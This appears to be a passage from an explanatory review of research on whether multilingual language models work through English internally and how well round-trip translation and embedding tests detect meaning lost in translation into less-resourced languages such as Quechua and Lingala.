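The researchers then retrained only Qwen's last two layers, using a few thousand exam questions. Qwen now used the intended language more than 99% of the time when given the same mixed prompts on exam subjects that the retraining had not covered. Its accuracy rose to 74%, perhaps because the training examples included correct reasoning. The middle layers were almost unchanged. Developers can therefore fix some off-target output without removing English from the middle of the model.

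The other model in the study, BLOOM-7.1B, shows that a model can avoid English internally and still answer poorly. With prompts entirely in the intended language, English stayed below 10% throughout its layers, but it got only 16% of the exam questions right. BLOOM is a smaller and older model, so its low score doesn't show that working through English would have helped.

### English words or shared concepts?

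The rival reading is that middle layers hold concepts shared by all languages, and that the logit lens turns them into English because English words are the nearest available. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers:

- The first shows that the text is about the speaker's group.
- The second is positive for English and negative for Tok Pisin.
- The third is positive if the group includes the listener and negative if it doesn't.

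Let the output matrix have the rows (2, 2, 0) for "we", (2, −2, 1) for "yumi" (including the listener) and (2, −2, −1) for "mipela" (excluding the listener). To score a word, multiply each number in the state by the matching number in the word's row and add the results. Leaving out the rescaling step, the probabilities are:

| Hidden state | "we" | "yumi" | "mipela" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, source "kita": (1, 1, 1) | 95% | 5% | 1% |
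| Middle layer, source "kami": (1, 1, −1) | 95% | 1% | 5% |
| Last layer, source "kita": (1, −1, 1) | 1% | 88% | 12% |
| Last layer, source "kami": (1, −1, −1) | 1% | 12% | 88% |

In the middle layer, the third number still holds the distinction, even though the logit lens gives "we" for both source words, as if the model had translated them into English. The later layers only have to change the second number to produce the right Tok Pisin word. If the model had replaced both source words with "we", the third number would be 0 and the last layer would give "yumi" and "mipela" equal chances. A model trained on few examples of the distinction might store it weakly, as 0.2 instead of 1, and would then give "yumi" a probability of only 59%, against 40% for "mipela".

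Experiments suggest that real models keep language and concept partly separate. Zhong and colleagues used 30 pairs of English and Japanese words to calculate the average change in Swallow's hidden states between layer 26 and the last layer. Adding this average to a state at layer 26 changed the top word from English to Japanese, much like changing the second number in the example. Schut and colleagues blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. Blending states this way didn't significantly change accuracy, though the models tended to answer in English.

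Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the separation with activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In one run, Llama-2-7B was translating the German word for "book" into Italian. In the other, it was translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second:

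- Up to layer 11, the copy made no difference, and the second run still produced the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it produced "limone", Italian for "lemon".
- From about layer 17 on, it produced "libro", Italian for "book".

The output language therefore enters the hidden state before the concept does, and the language can change while the concept stays the same. Dumas and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for one concept across several source languages and had the model translate the average. The translations improved, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if each state were tied to its own language. A plausible reason is that a word's extra meanings differ between languages, so averaging leaves mostly the meaning the languages share.

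This is good evidence against a separate store of concepts for each language, but it doesn't rule out that the model works through English words. If the model had turned every source word into the English "book", the average would also have worked.

Two other studies found similar sharing. In 2025, Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity linked to a recognizable idea. According to Tamo and colleagues, the same line of research also suggests English is often the default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a series of models on different mixtures of languages and found nearly identical representations across languages, with differences emerging in later layers. The paper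 calls these "pivot language representations", but others would call them shared concepts, so part of the dispute is about terms.

### Newer experiments complicate both readings

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended patching to whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

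When the good run was a translation into English, copying its state at layer 15 or 16 switched most of the bad run's output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the state at these layers encoded the output language but not the sentence's content. From layer 17, the state from the matching sentence worked better than the unrelated one, which means it now encoded content too. Most switches to a specific language other than English came later, around layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, though the change was more gradual in Llama.

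Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as an English default. But the states they copied came from translations into English, so the switch alone doesn't show that English is the default in other translations. The order of the stages also fits both readings. The model could be preparing an English draft, since the content arrives while the state is still set to English, or language could be a separate setting, since the English signal is independent of the content.

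The measurements are also in doubt. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states: the ordinary logit lens; the tuned lens, which first corrects a middle state to make it more like a final one; and a cluster method, which compares each state with clusters of states from texts in known languages. The logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two favored the languages of the task. In Llama-3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed a lot of English at layers where the cluster method already favored the task's language.

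Each of the three methods has its own bias. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output, which could hide an intermediate English stage. The cluster method learns from states produced by text in each input language, so it is likely to detect the input language. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known right answer to check the methods against. A figure such as Gemma's 71% therefore depends partly on the choice of lens. Comparisons between models are more reliable, and English was generally weaker in models with broader multilingual ability.

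### Does an English latent language change the output?

Even if a model has an English stage, every layer can still draw on the hidden states of the source words, whereas the second step of an explicit pivot has only the English text. A distinction missing from the state that decodes as "we" may still be available from the state for "kami", so an English stage can lose meaning but doesn't necessarily do so.

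Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. The middle layers favored September, when American schools typically start. The correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers, but September didn't reach the output. In Swallow, September appeared in just one layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. The example suggests that a latent language can bring cultural assumptions with it and that later layers can correct them. It doesn't show how often the correction fails, or whether it would work for a country that appeared much less in the training data.

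Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested whether models answer less accurately when their latent language is disturbed. They gave three small models, with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters, one-word questions about translations and facts about countries. Before each question, they inserted long passages about Japanese, American or Chinese culture that filled 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input. They compared accuracy with a score for how consistently the model kept to one latent language.

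Ozaki and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the latent language became less consistent. In LLM-jp-3, it often did. For one translation task, the correlation between inconsistency and accuracy was −0.85 with Chinese passages and −1.0 with Japanese ones. In other models and tasks, the correlation was weak or positive, reaching 0.98. They conclude that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary for good performance.

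This is weak evidence either way. Each correlation came from only a handful of settings, and some reflect almost no change in the latent language. When Gemma-3 answered English questions after English passages, its accuracy fell from 29% to 12% while its inconsistency score, rounded to two decimal places, stayed at 0.02, yet the correlation was 0.98. Long irrelevant passages can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to latent language. Most importantly, the study measured whether the latent language was consistent and whether a single word was right, not whether English in the middle layers makes a translation milder, drops a level of respect or changes who did what.

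Schut and colleagues say that English-centered processing makes models perform worse in other languages. But scarce training data could cause both. A model that has seen little Khmer may depend more on English internally and also translate Khmer badly, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that depending on English causes the bad translations.

Activation patching could provide a more direct test. Researchers could have a model translate pairs of Indonesian messages that differ only in "kita" and "kami" into Tok Pisin. They would then copy the middle-layer states, including those for the source words, from the "kita" translation into the "kami" translation. If the output changed from "mipela" to "yumi", the distinction was still present at the apparently English stage. If copying the middle states didn't change the output but copying earlier states did, the distinction was lost between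 those layers. Weakening the English part of the middle states would then show whether English was responsible. The same design would work for the three forms of "you" in Urdu and Bengali. The experiments described above didn't include this test, so they don't show whether an English latent language causes meaning shift.

### Few of the languages tested are less-resourced

Most of this evidence comes from languages with plenty of text:

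| Study | Languages tested, besides English |
|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | Chinese, French, German, Russian |
| Schut and colleagues | Dutch, French, German, Mandarin |
| Zhong and colleagues | Chinese, French, Japanese |
| Tamo and colleagues | Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish |
| Ozaki and colleagues | Chinese, Japanese |
| Dumas and colleagues, first experiment | Chinese, French, German, Italian |
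| Bayazit and colleagues | Up to 26, including Icelandic, Marathi and Urdu |
| Qian and Scherrer | Several, including Kashmiri, Khmer and Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) |

Schut and colleagues call Dutch and Mandarin "lower-resource", but only because some of their models had little training in them. Bayazit and colleagues cover the most languages, but say they leave out very low-resource ones. The range of models is also limited, because these methods require access to a model's internal numbers. Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude, the evidence comes from openly available models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

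Kashmiri is the clearest case of a less-resourced language in the table. When Gemma-3-4B translated into Kashmiri, the copied states changed the language and the content at the same layer, whereas they usually changed the language first. Its Kashmiri translations were also very poor, averaging 0.13 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Qian and Scherrer suggest that the model's grasp of Kashmiri was so weak that almost any other signal could override it.

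An automatic language identifier labeled 92% of the model's translations from English into Kashmiri as Hindi. Such tools can confuse related languages, so some of that text may have been Kashmiri. If the labels were mostly right, the model was mostly writing in a larger related language, much as LLM-jp's middle layers favored Japanese when LLM-jp was writing Chinese.

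## What round-trip translation tests show

Round-trip translation, or back-translation, is a simpler way to look for lost meaning than examining a model's internal states. Researchers translate a text into another language and back, then compare the result with the original. If "Take one tablet before meals" comes back from Quechua as "Take one tablet after meals", a person who knows no Quechua can see that something went wrong. The method doesn't require a human translation for comparison or a grader who knows the language, both of which are hard to find for a less-resourced language.

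*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) traces the method to a 1970 paper by Richard Brislin on translation for cross-cultural research. In Brislin's procedure, one bilingual person translates a text and another translates it back without seeing the original. In recent tests, a single model usually translates in both directions. In their M-GATE test, Burkert and colleagues request the return translation separately, with no other context, so the model cannot just repeat the original English sentence.

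### How a wrong translation can come back right

Errors can cancel out in a round-trip test. If a nurse's "we" excludes the patient but the model writes the Indonesian "kita", which includes them, "kita" still translates back to "we". The English matches, but an Indonesian patient would have read the wrong message. Similarly, a word-for-word translation of an idiom such as "It's raining cats and dogs" may make no sense to its readers and still translate back to the original English.

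An untranslated word also looks perfect in a round-trip test. If a model leaves "affidavit" in English in a Quechua sentence, the word comes back unchanged. Untranslated text was among the failures that Wu and colleagues collected from commercial language models in 2025, so Skorobogat and colleagues go too far when they argue that only older statistical systems had this flaw.

A good translation can also fail the test. Indonesian "dia" is a correct translation of "she", but it also means "he" and may be translated back that way. A bad result doesn't show which of the two translations caused the error. This matters for less-resourced languages because models often understand them better than they write them, and a health agency sending out leaflets needs to know how well the model writes the language.

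Studies disagree about how much these faults matter in practice. Burkert and colleagues cite Aiken and Park (2010), who found that the quality of a round trip correlated with human ratings of the one-way translation. But Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, cite Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), who found that the similarity between a sentence and its round-trip version was only weakly related to human ratings for English and German, and moderately related for English and Chinese.

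### The Lost in Translation benchmark

In April 2026, Skorobogat and colleagues released a harder version of the test, called Lost in Translation. It has 200 English texts. A fifth are abstracts of academic papers, a fifth are informal writing, and the rest test meaning beyond the literal words, such as politeness, implication and the links between sentences. Each text passes through four languages before returning to English, which makes five translations. Each model runs every text through eight such chains, for a total of 1,600 cases.

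Three chains use well-resourced languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. Three are classed as medium-resource. The two low-resource chains are:

- Africa: Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic
- South America: Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani

Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English with the original and lists the errors. It follows Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that sorts translation errors by type and severity and deducts points for each. A minor error, such as slightly awkward wording, costs 1 point. A major error, such as a significant shift in meaning, costs 5, and a critical one, such as an invention or a complete loss of meaning, costs 25. With *a* minor, *b* major and *c* critical errors, the score is

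*S* = 100 − *a* − 5*b* − 25*c*

and a text passes if it scores at least 80. A single critical error gives 75 and fails the text. Four major errors give exactly 80, so a text whose meaning has shifted significantly in four places still passes. The automated tool that changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's statement made what this scheme would probably count as a major error. If the tool had done so only once, the statement would have scored 95. A pass therefore means that a text is broadly usable, which is a lower standard than faithfulness.

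The researchers tested 22 versions of models from ten families. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for five of them:

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
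| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash passed an average of 59.2% across the two low-resource chains, and the next-best model, Gemma 4, passed 32.0%. Sixteen of the 22 versions passed fewer than 10%. Because all the chains have the same length and start from the same 200 texts, the languages must account for most of the gap between 97.0% and 59.2%.

Even so, a chain with one less-resourced language doesn't always collapse. The Southeast Asian chain ends with Tagalog, which makes up about 0.01% of the web pages in Common Crawl, and Gemini 3 Flash passed 93.0% of the texts in that chain. Quechua and Guarani each have about a tenth of Tagalog's share.

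The low-resource figures may still overstate how well the models preserve meaning. The judge is given only the first and last texts, so it cannot detect a model that writes Spanish when asked for Quechua. Much of the meaning would survive in Spanish and the final English could pass, but a Quechua reader would have received nothing usable. This could explain why Nemotron-3-Nano, the weakest model in the test, passed none of the 200 texts on the chain through Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish and Persian, but nine on the one through Quechua and Guarani. Someone would have to read the intermediate translations to confirm this.

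All but one of these models have openly available weights, and none is among today's strongest. Skorobogat and colleagues' paper gives no scores for later flagship models, so the best evidence on newer ones comes from M-GATE, published in August 2026. Its original sentences were too easy for four recent strong models, which averaged 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5. Burkert and colleagues then replaced 22 of the 100 sentences and began reporting results on the hardest 50, where models score from 0.40 to 0.82 out of 1. Because M-GATE uses one language at a time and a different scale, these figures can't be converted into pass rates on the South American chain. But the gap between languages is narrowing, so current models would probably pass more than 40%.

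### Slang, idioms and reasoning

Informal text was the hardest category. On average, the 22 versions passed 30.8% of informal texts, compared with 61.5% of the passages that tested basic literal meaning. Gemini 3 Flash passed 80.3% of the informal texts, but no other model reached 60%. For Swahili or Guarani speakers, these results probably matter more than those for academic abstracts, since people write to relatives, clinics and employers in everyday language.

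Scientific and technical abstracts came second to last, with 48.8% passing. That result is less certain, because the same abstracts received the highest average of any category when the researchers had the judge give each text a single mark out of 100 instead of listing its errors. A technical passage may contain several small errors that add up to a fail under MQM, even if the main point is preserved. Informal text came last under both methods.

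Skorobogat and colleagues ran 60 more passages through the same eight chains to see whether the classic faults distort the results. Passages with idioms and cultural metaphors had the lowest average pass rate, at 35.3%. Those that used physical words for abstract ideas, such as "a heavy decision", had the highest, at 54.8%. Models that did well on the main test also did well here. The researchers add that stronger models usually carry an awkward translation forward instead of repairing it, so the awkwardness is still visible at the end.

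They conclude that the method has largely overcome its old criticisms, but neither observation establishes that. The extra passages were also round trips, so they miss the same kinds of errors as the main test, and two tests that miss the same errors can easily rank models in the same order. With idioms, a literal translation carried through every step can hide the error. If "it's raining cats and dogs" is translated word for word each time, the original English comes back intact, even though readers of the translations would not learn that it is raining hard.

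Burkert and colleagues found that idioms mostly survived, which seems to contradict the 35.3%. But they passed their texts through one language instead of four, and they told their judges to give full marks if an idiom came back in plain words, such as "raining heavily". Skorobogat and colleagues' judge also deducts points for changes of tone and style. Both results can be right if models usually keep an idiom's basic meaning but lose its tone and style.

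Many models come in a version that writes out its reasoning before answering. Skorobogat and colleagues tested seven models both with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version had a higher overall pass rate in five of them. GLM-5, for example, rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. On informal text, reasoning lowered the pass rate in four models and raised it in three, and the two largest changes were improvements. These results don't support the paper's key finding well, which is that reasoning often makes translation worse, especially for informal text.

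On the low-resource chains, the reasoning version did better in six of the seven pairs, though often only by a point or two. Burkert and colleagues, who tested more models, found that reasoning reliably improves translation. So someone who needs a Quechua translation from a model that offers both modes should probably turn reasoning on.

### What 40% means after five translations

The 40.0% for the South American chain doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Flash gets 60% of Quechua translations wrong. Each text went through five translations, and a failure at any of them could sink it. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then

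*p*⁵ = 0.40, so *p* = 0.40^(1/5) ≈ 0.83

Each translation would then succeed about 83% of the time. The same calculation gives about 95% per translation for the African chain and 99.4% for the high-resource chains. These numbers are a better guide to how often a single translation succeeds than the raw pass rates, but the assumptions behind them are doubtful.

The steps are almost certainly not equally reliable. The South American chain runs from English to Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani and back to English. Suppose the model succeeds 99% of the time when translating into Portuguese, and 95% of the time when translating out of Quechua or Guarani. An overall rate of 40% would then mean that it succeeds only about 67% of the time at each of the other two steps, into Quechua and into Guarani. The 83% figure would be too high for those two steps, which matter most to speakers of Quechua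 and Guarani.

Failures at different steps are probably not independent either. A text full of slang is likely to cause trouble at every step, while a simple one may pass them all. In an extreme case, 60% of the texts would fail at the first translation into Quechua and the other 40% would never fail. The pass rate for that step alone would then be 40%, the same as for the whole chain.

The pass mark creates a further problem because deductions add up along the chain. Suppose each translation introduces one new major error. Each would score 95 on its own and pass comfortably, but the final text would score 75 and fail, giving the chain a pass rate of zero. A later step can also undo an earlier error by luck, which raises the final score.

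So the chain cannot give a success rate for Quechua, or even show whether the Quechua or the Guarani step caused more damage. Skorobogat and colleagues chose chains as a stress test. They accept that chains hide how a model performs in a single language, and they recommend separate tests for that. A single round trip would be more informative for anyone deciding whether to trust a translation from Quechua.

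### A correlation based on six models

Skorobogat and colleagues support their method by comparing it with LMArena, a site that rates chatbots based on users' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranking of models by round-trip pass rate had a correlation of 0.94 with the LMArena ranking. The correlation was −0.09 for a popular test made up of translated mathematics problems and −0.26 for another popular test, made up of exam questions on regional knowledge.

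The 0.94 comes from six model versions: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without reasoning. For *n* items without ties, a rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. With six items, swapping two neighbors makes Σ*d*² equal to 2, which gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The two rankings were therefore identical except for one pair of neighbors.

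This agreement is unlikely to be luck. Only six of the 720 possible orderings of six items agree this closely or better, a probability of about 0.8%, which matches the researchers' figure. But that calculation treats the six items as unrelated, when they are three pairs of close relatives. A different choice of models could also change the correlation considerably. The researchers say they present it to show a direction, not as a standalone test.

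The comparison also used only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and it used single round trips instead of chains. It left out the two low-resource chains, which could hardly have been checked with these models anyway, because the six versions passed between 0.2% and 7.2% of the texts on those chains, too few to rank them with confidence. LMArena users vote on answers to all kinds of requests, so a high rating shows that people like a model's answers, not that its translations are faithful to the source text.

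Burkert and colleagues checked their method more directly by comparing their three judge models' scores with those of three professional annotators on 300 round trips. The correlation was 0.78, which is good evidence that small models can compare two English texts about as people do. The method is designed to avoid judging the translation in the middle, so this result isn't evidence about that translation.

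### Losses usually come early

If each translation loses some meaning, repeating the round trip should increase the loss. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and in both, much of the loss came early.

In *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues measured how round-trip translation affects software that uses the translated text. They sent English texts through eight languages and back, then gave the results to software that had performed well on the originals. The tasks were extracting findings from radiology reports and retrieving relevant texts. Performance fell over the early round trips and then stabilized.

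It fell further for languages that the US State Department classes as harder for English speakers to learn, with a correlation of at least 0.83. The researchers therefore call the damage systematic, meaning that its size is predictable, not that the errors lean in one direction. Five of the eight languages are Western European and the other three are Chinese, Hindi and Thai, so the correlation mostly reflects a difference between those two groups.

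Kopanov and Atanasova sent 200 English passages through Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, alone and in pairs, and repeated each round trip ten times. AI models had written the passages, which covered ten genres from contracts to film reviews. The researchers scored overlap in wording separately from preservation of meaning, using an automatic score trained on human ratings of translations. On the Bulgarian routes, they found three patterns:

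- OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did all its damage in the first round trip. In one set of passages, its meaning score was 0.639 after one round and 0.640 after ten.
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano kept drifting. Between the first round and the tenth, Haiku lost about 5% to 10% of its score and GPT-5 nano lost 8% to 19%.
- Google Translate, which the researchers reached through an unofficial tool, stopped changing after about five rounds.

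Google Translate always gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back from a round trip unchanged, later rounds won't change it either. The language models choose their words partly at random, so any round can change the text again. GPT-4o mini was set to vary less than the other two, which may be why its text stayed stable.

A meaning score can stay level from round to round even when the text contains an error. In one contract, GPT-4o mini changed "affiliates" to "subsidiaries". A company's affiliates include its subsidiaries but can also include its parent company, so the change could narrow who the contract protects. Later rounds can then reproduce "subsidiaries" perfectly. After ten rounds, the clause's meaning score was 0.817, one of the higher scores in the study.

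Similar wording was a poor guide to similar meaning. After ten rounds through Bulgarian, Google Translate's output shared slightly more wording with the originals than GPT-5 nano's did (0.454 against 0.431), but its meaning score was much lower (0.331 against 0.559). Kopanov and Atanasova read 54 pairs of texts themselves. Of 13 legal texts with high meaning scores, ten contained changes that could matter in law, including "harassment" becoming "violence". In another clause, which listed who was protected from liability, all four language-model round trips they checked dropped the word "officers". Errors that repeat like this are not independent, but one clause is far too little to show that meaning shifts in a consistent direction.

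These results also bear on the 83% estimate, because if a model does most of its damage in the first round, the steps of a chain are not equally risky, even before Quechua is added. Adding Russian after Bulgarian made little difference to the language models' meaning scores, which changed by no more than 0.034 on average. For well-resourced languages, a longer chain isn't necessarily much worse than a short one. No one has repeated the experiment with Quechua or Hausa, where each round might do more damage.

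These studies reach conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Kopanov and Atanasova conclude that round trips consistently fail to preserve meaning, and rate even their best results "poor" on average, while Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of texts on Skorobogat and colleagues' high-resource chains, which include the same three languages. Part of the difference is that Kopanov and Atanasova tested smaller and mostly older models, and the rest is probably due to the scoring. Kopanov and Atanasova set their own cutoffs for "poor", and their meaning score penalizes some harmless rewording, whereas Skorobogat and colleagues' test lets a text pass with four major errors. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how often meaning changes, but comparisons between languages or models under a single scoring method are more trustworthy.

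### Scarce data or distance from English?

Quechua has little text online, and its grammar is very different from that of English, with the verb usually coming last. Either could explain why it fares badly. Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had six open models translate English news sentences into 37 languages and back, and used embeddings to score how similar the result was to the original. They compared the scores with each language's share of web text and with its distance from English in sentence structure.

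A language's distance from English mattered more than how much web text it had. Distance had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.72 with the scores, so languages built less like English tended to do worse. The correlation with the amount of web text was weaker, between 0.20 and 0.51. Korean, for example, did worse than its amount of web text would predict. A measure combining distance and data reached 0.70 to 0.74, but the researchers chose the weights that best fit these same results, which inflates the correlation.

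Burkert and colleagues found a much stronger link with data, 0.86. The choice of languages probably explains most of the disagreement. Guo and Sasano left out every language with less than 0.1% of web pages, so the language with the most text in their study has roughly 60 times as much as the one with the least. In M-GATE, German has about 60,000 times as much as Dzongkha. Grammar can matter when all the languages have a reasonable amount of text, but the lack of data outweighs it when some have almost none. More text should therefore help Quechua a great deal, but even with as much text as Korean has, it might still lag behind Spanish.

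### Meaning that starts in Quechua

All of these tests start with English sentences, so they check only whether another language can express what an English speaker chose to say. They can't show what happens to distinctions that English doesn't make, because the original sentences don't contain them.

Cusco Quechua, the variety in M-GATE, has endings that show how the speaker knows something. "Parashanmi" and "parashansi" both mean "it is raining", but the first implies that the speaker has seen the rain and the second that someone else reported it. In a witness statement, this is the difference between testimony and hearsay. A round-trip test that starts with the English sentence "It is raining" will give the model a perfect score whichever ending it picks. If a model dropped this information whenever it translated a Quechua statement into English, none of these tests would detect it.

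The scoring rules further limit what these tests can detect. Burkert and colleagues told their judges to ignore changes of register as long as the meaning survived, and they left out puns and deliberately ambiguous sentences because a round trip cannot preserve them. These choices are sensible for comparing models. But under the register rule, a model could address a courtroom judge as it would a child, in every language that marks the difference, and lose no points.

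Running the test the other way, from Quechua to English and back, would cover some of this. Researchers could take pairs of statements that differ only in "-mi" and "-si" and check whether both endings return. They would need pairs because a model that always wrote "-mi" would still get half the statements right. The method would lose its main convenience, that everyone involved can work in English, because someone would have to compare two Quechua texts. But that person would not need to know English, and Quechua speakers who know no English are much easier to find than translators who know both languages.

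## What embedding measurements of Lingala and Russian show

In *Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs*, Litvinova and Zavarzina (2026) translated Lingala and Russian texts into English and back. Lingala is a Bantu language with tens of millions of speakers, mainly in the two Congos. The researchers compared the texts before and after translation with an embedding model instead of a human reader, measuring how far each text's embedding moved.

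The Lingala embeddings moved much further. The researchers, from Voronezh State Pedagogical University in Russia, conclude that passing text through English makes the structure of meaning in Lingala "collapse" and pushes it in a consistent direction. However, the only Lingala back-translation they print is in Spanish.

### How the study worked

The 483 Russian texts were descriptions and stories that native speakers had written for an earlier research collection. For Lingala, the researchers used a collection of more than 500,000 short lines from the team behind No Language Left Behind, a Meta translation project. The lines were already in lower case, without punctuation or digits. The researchers joined every six consecutive lines into one document to best match the length of the Russian texts (74 to 244 words), then picked 483 documents at random.

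OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini translated each text into English and back. Its prompt included instructions to preserve meaning, register and names, and to avoid unnecessary rephrasing. Another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, then converted each original into a single whole-document embedding, *e*, and each back-translation into another, *e*′.

The first measure, self-similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two:

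cos(*e*, *e*′) = (*e* · *e*′) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*e*′‖)

A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

The second measure is neighbor overlap. *N* is the set of 20 texts in the same language group that are closest to the original, and *N*′ is the set of 20 closest to the back-translation:

overlap = |*N* ∩ *N*′| / |*N* ∪ *N*′|

The numerator counts the texts in both sets, and the denominator counts the texts in either. For example, a story about a funeral should still be closest to other funeral stories after a round trip.

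The third measure looks for a direction. The researchers averaged the embeddings of a few "good" words, subtracted the average for a few "bad" words, and called the result an axis, *a*. Drift is the change in a text's position along it:

drift = cos(*e*′, *a*) − cos(*e*, *a*)

A positive value means the text moved toward the good words. The Russian axis contrasted the words for honesty, dignity and justice with those for lie, betrayal and meanness. The Lingala axis contrasted "malamu" (good) and "bosantu" (purity or virtue) with "mabe" (bad) and "mbindo" (impurity).

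| Measure | Russian | Lingala |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity, mean | 0.922 | 0.329 |
| Neighbor overlap, mean | 0.453 | 0.075 |
| Axis drift, median | 0.003 | 0.036 |

The overlap scores can be converted to counts of shared neighbors. Two sets of 20 that share *m* texts contain 40 − *m* different texts in total, so their overlap is *m*/(40 − *m*). The median Russian text scored 0.429, or 12/28, which means it kept 12 of its 20 neighbors. The median Lingala text scored 0.081, or 3/37, so it kept three. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one text on average, so the Lingala texts kept some of their original position.

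### The Spanish "Lingala"

The printed Lingala example is about someone who comes home and serves God under a communist government. The version labeled as its Lingala back-translation is in Spanish and begins "Mi retorné al país de dos maneras." Litvinova and Zavarzina call it fluent, although "Mi retorné" is a grammatical mistake. They also say it makes the speaker's commitment and sense of duty more neutral, but they don't mention that it is in the wrong language.

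Their reading of the tone is also doubtful. The Lingala "nasengelaki" ("I had to") becomes "tenía que", which means the same, and the speaker still holds on to the truth. The meaning changes more clearly with "elingi koloba" ("that is to say"), which is translated word for word into Spanish, so the speaker is "wanting to tell myself" something. The translation did change the meaning, but the embedding scores combine that change with the switch from Lingala to Spanish.

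A change of language alone can lower a score, so a Spanish text could keep everything a Lingala text meant and still score badly. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared sentences with their translations and with unrelated sentences in the original language. In 36.2% of comparisons, the unrelated sentence was closer to the original than the translation was. Those embeddings came from models with no special training for comparing texts, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to text-embedding-3-small.

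Spanish output would also distort the comparison of neighbors. If the researchers looked for each back-translation's neighbors among the other back-translations, a Spanish text's nearest neighbors would tend to be other Spanish texts, whatever they were about. If they looked among the Lingala originals, a Spanish text would be far from all of them, and small incidental differences could determine which 20 were nearest. The paper's description fits either procedure.

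One example cannot show how often this happened. *Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* does not report any check of which language the texts were in and links to no data or code, so outsiders cannot count the Spanish texts. It also does not specify whether the prompt named Lingala in full or used the study's own tag, "LN", which a model could misread.

In the published scores, three-quarters of the Lingala texts had a self-similarity of 0.387 or less. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) used the same embedding model in 13 languages and found an average similarity of 0.657 between two different people's answers to the same prompt. Most of the Lingala texts therefore resembled their own back-translations much less than two people's answers usually resemble each other. A few outputs in Spanish couldn't have lowered the scores this far. Either most of the outputs were in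 the wrong language, or something else made the Lingala scores low as well.

Another possible cause is that gpt-4o-mini wrote very poor Lingala. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had speakers of these two West African languages rate translations by this model and two others. The Hausa translations averaged 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, but those in Fongbe, a language with 2.3 million speakers, averaged 1.0 to 2.2. Lingala might fall anywhere in that range, but newer models would probably do better than gpt-4o-mini, which dates from 2024.

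### Can the embedding model read Lingala?

Embedding models vary widely in how well they handle African languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) tested 15 models on tasks in up to 59 languages. Scores for matching sentences with their translations ranged from 3.0 to 85.8 out of 100. Google's embedding model scored 72.2, but the main comparison included no OpenAI model, so it doesn't show how well text-embedding-3-small represents Lingala.

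Litvinova and Zavarzina accept that the model may represent some languages less well than others, but they argue that their results are still reliable because they compare each text only with its own back-translation. That would work if the model placed Lingala texts with the same meaning close together, but whether it does is in doubt. A model that represents Lingala poorly might group texts by spelling, and a good paraphrase could then be placed far from the original.

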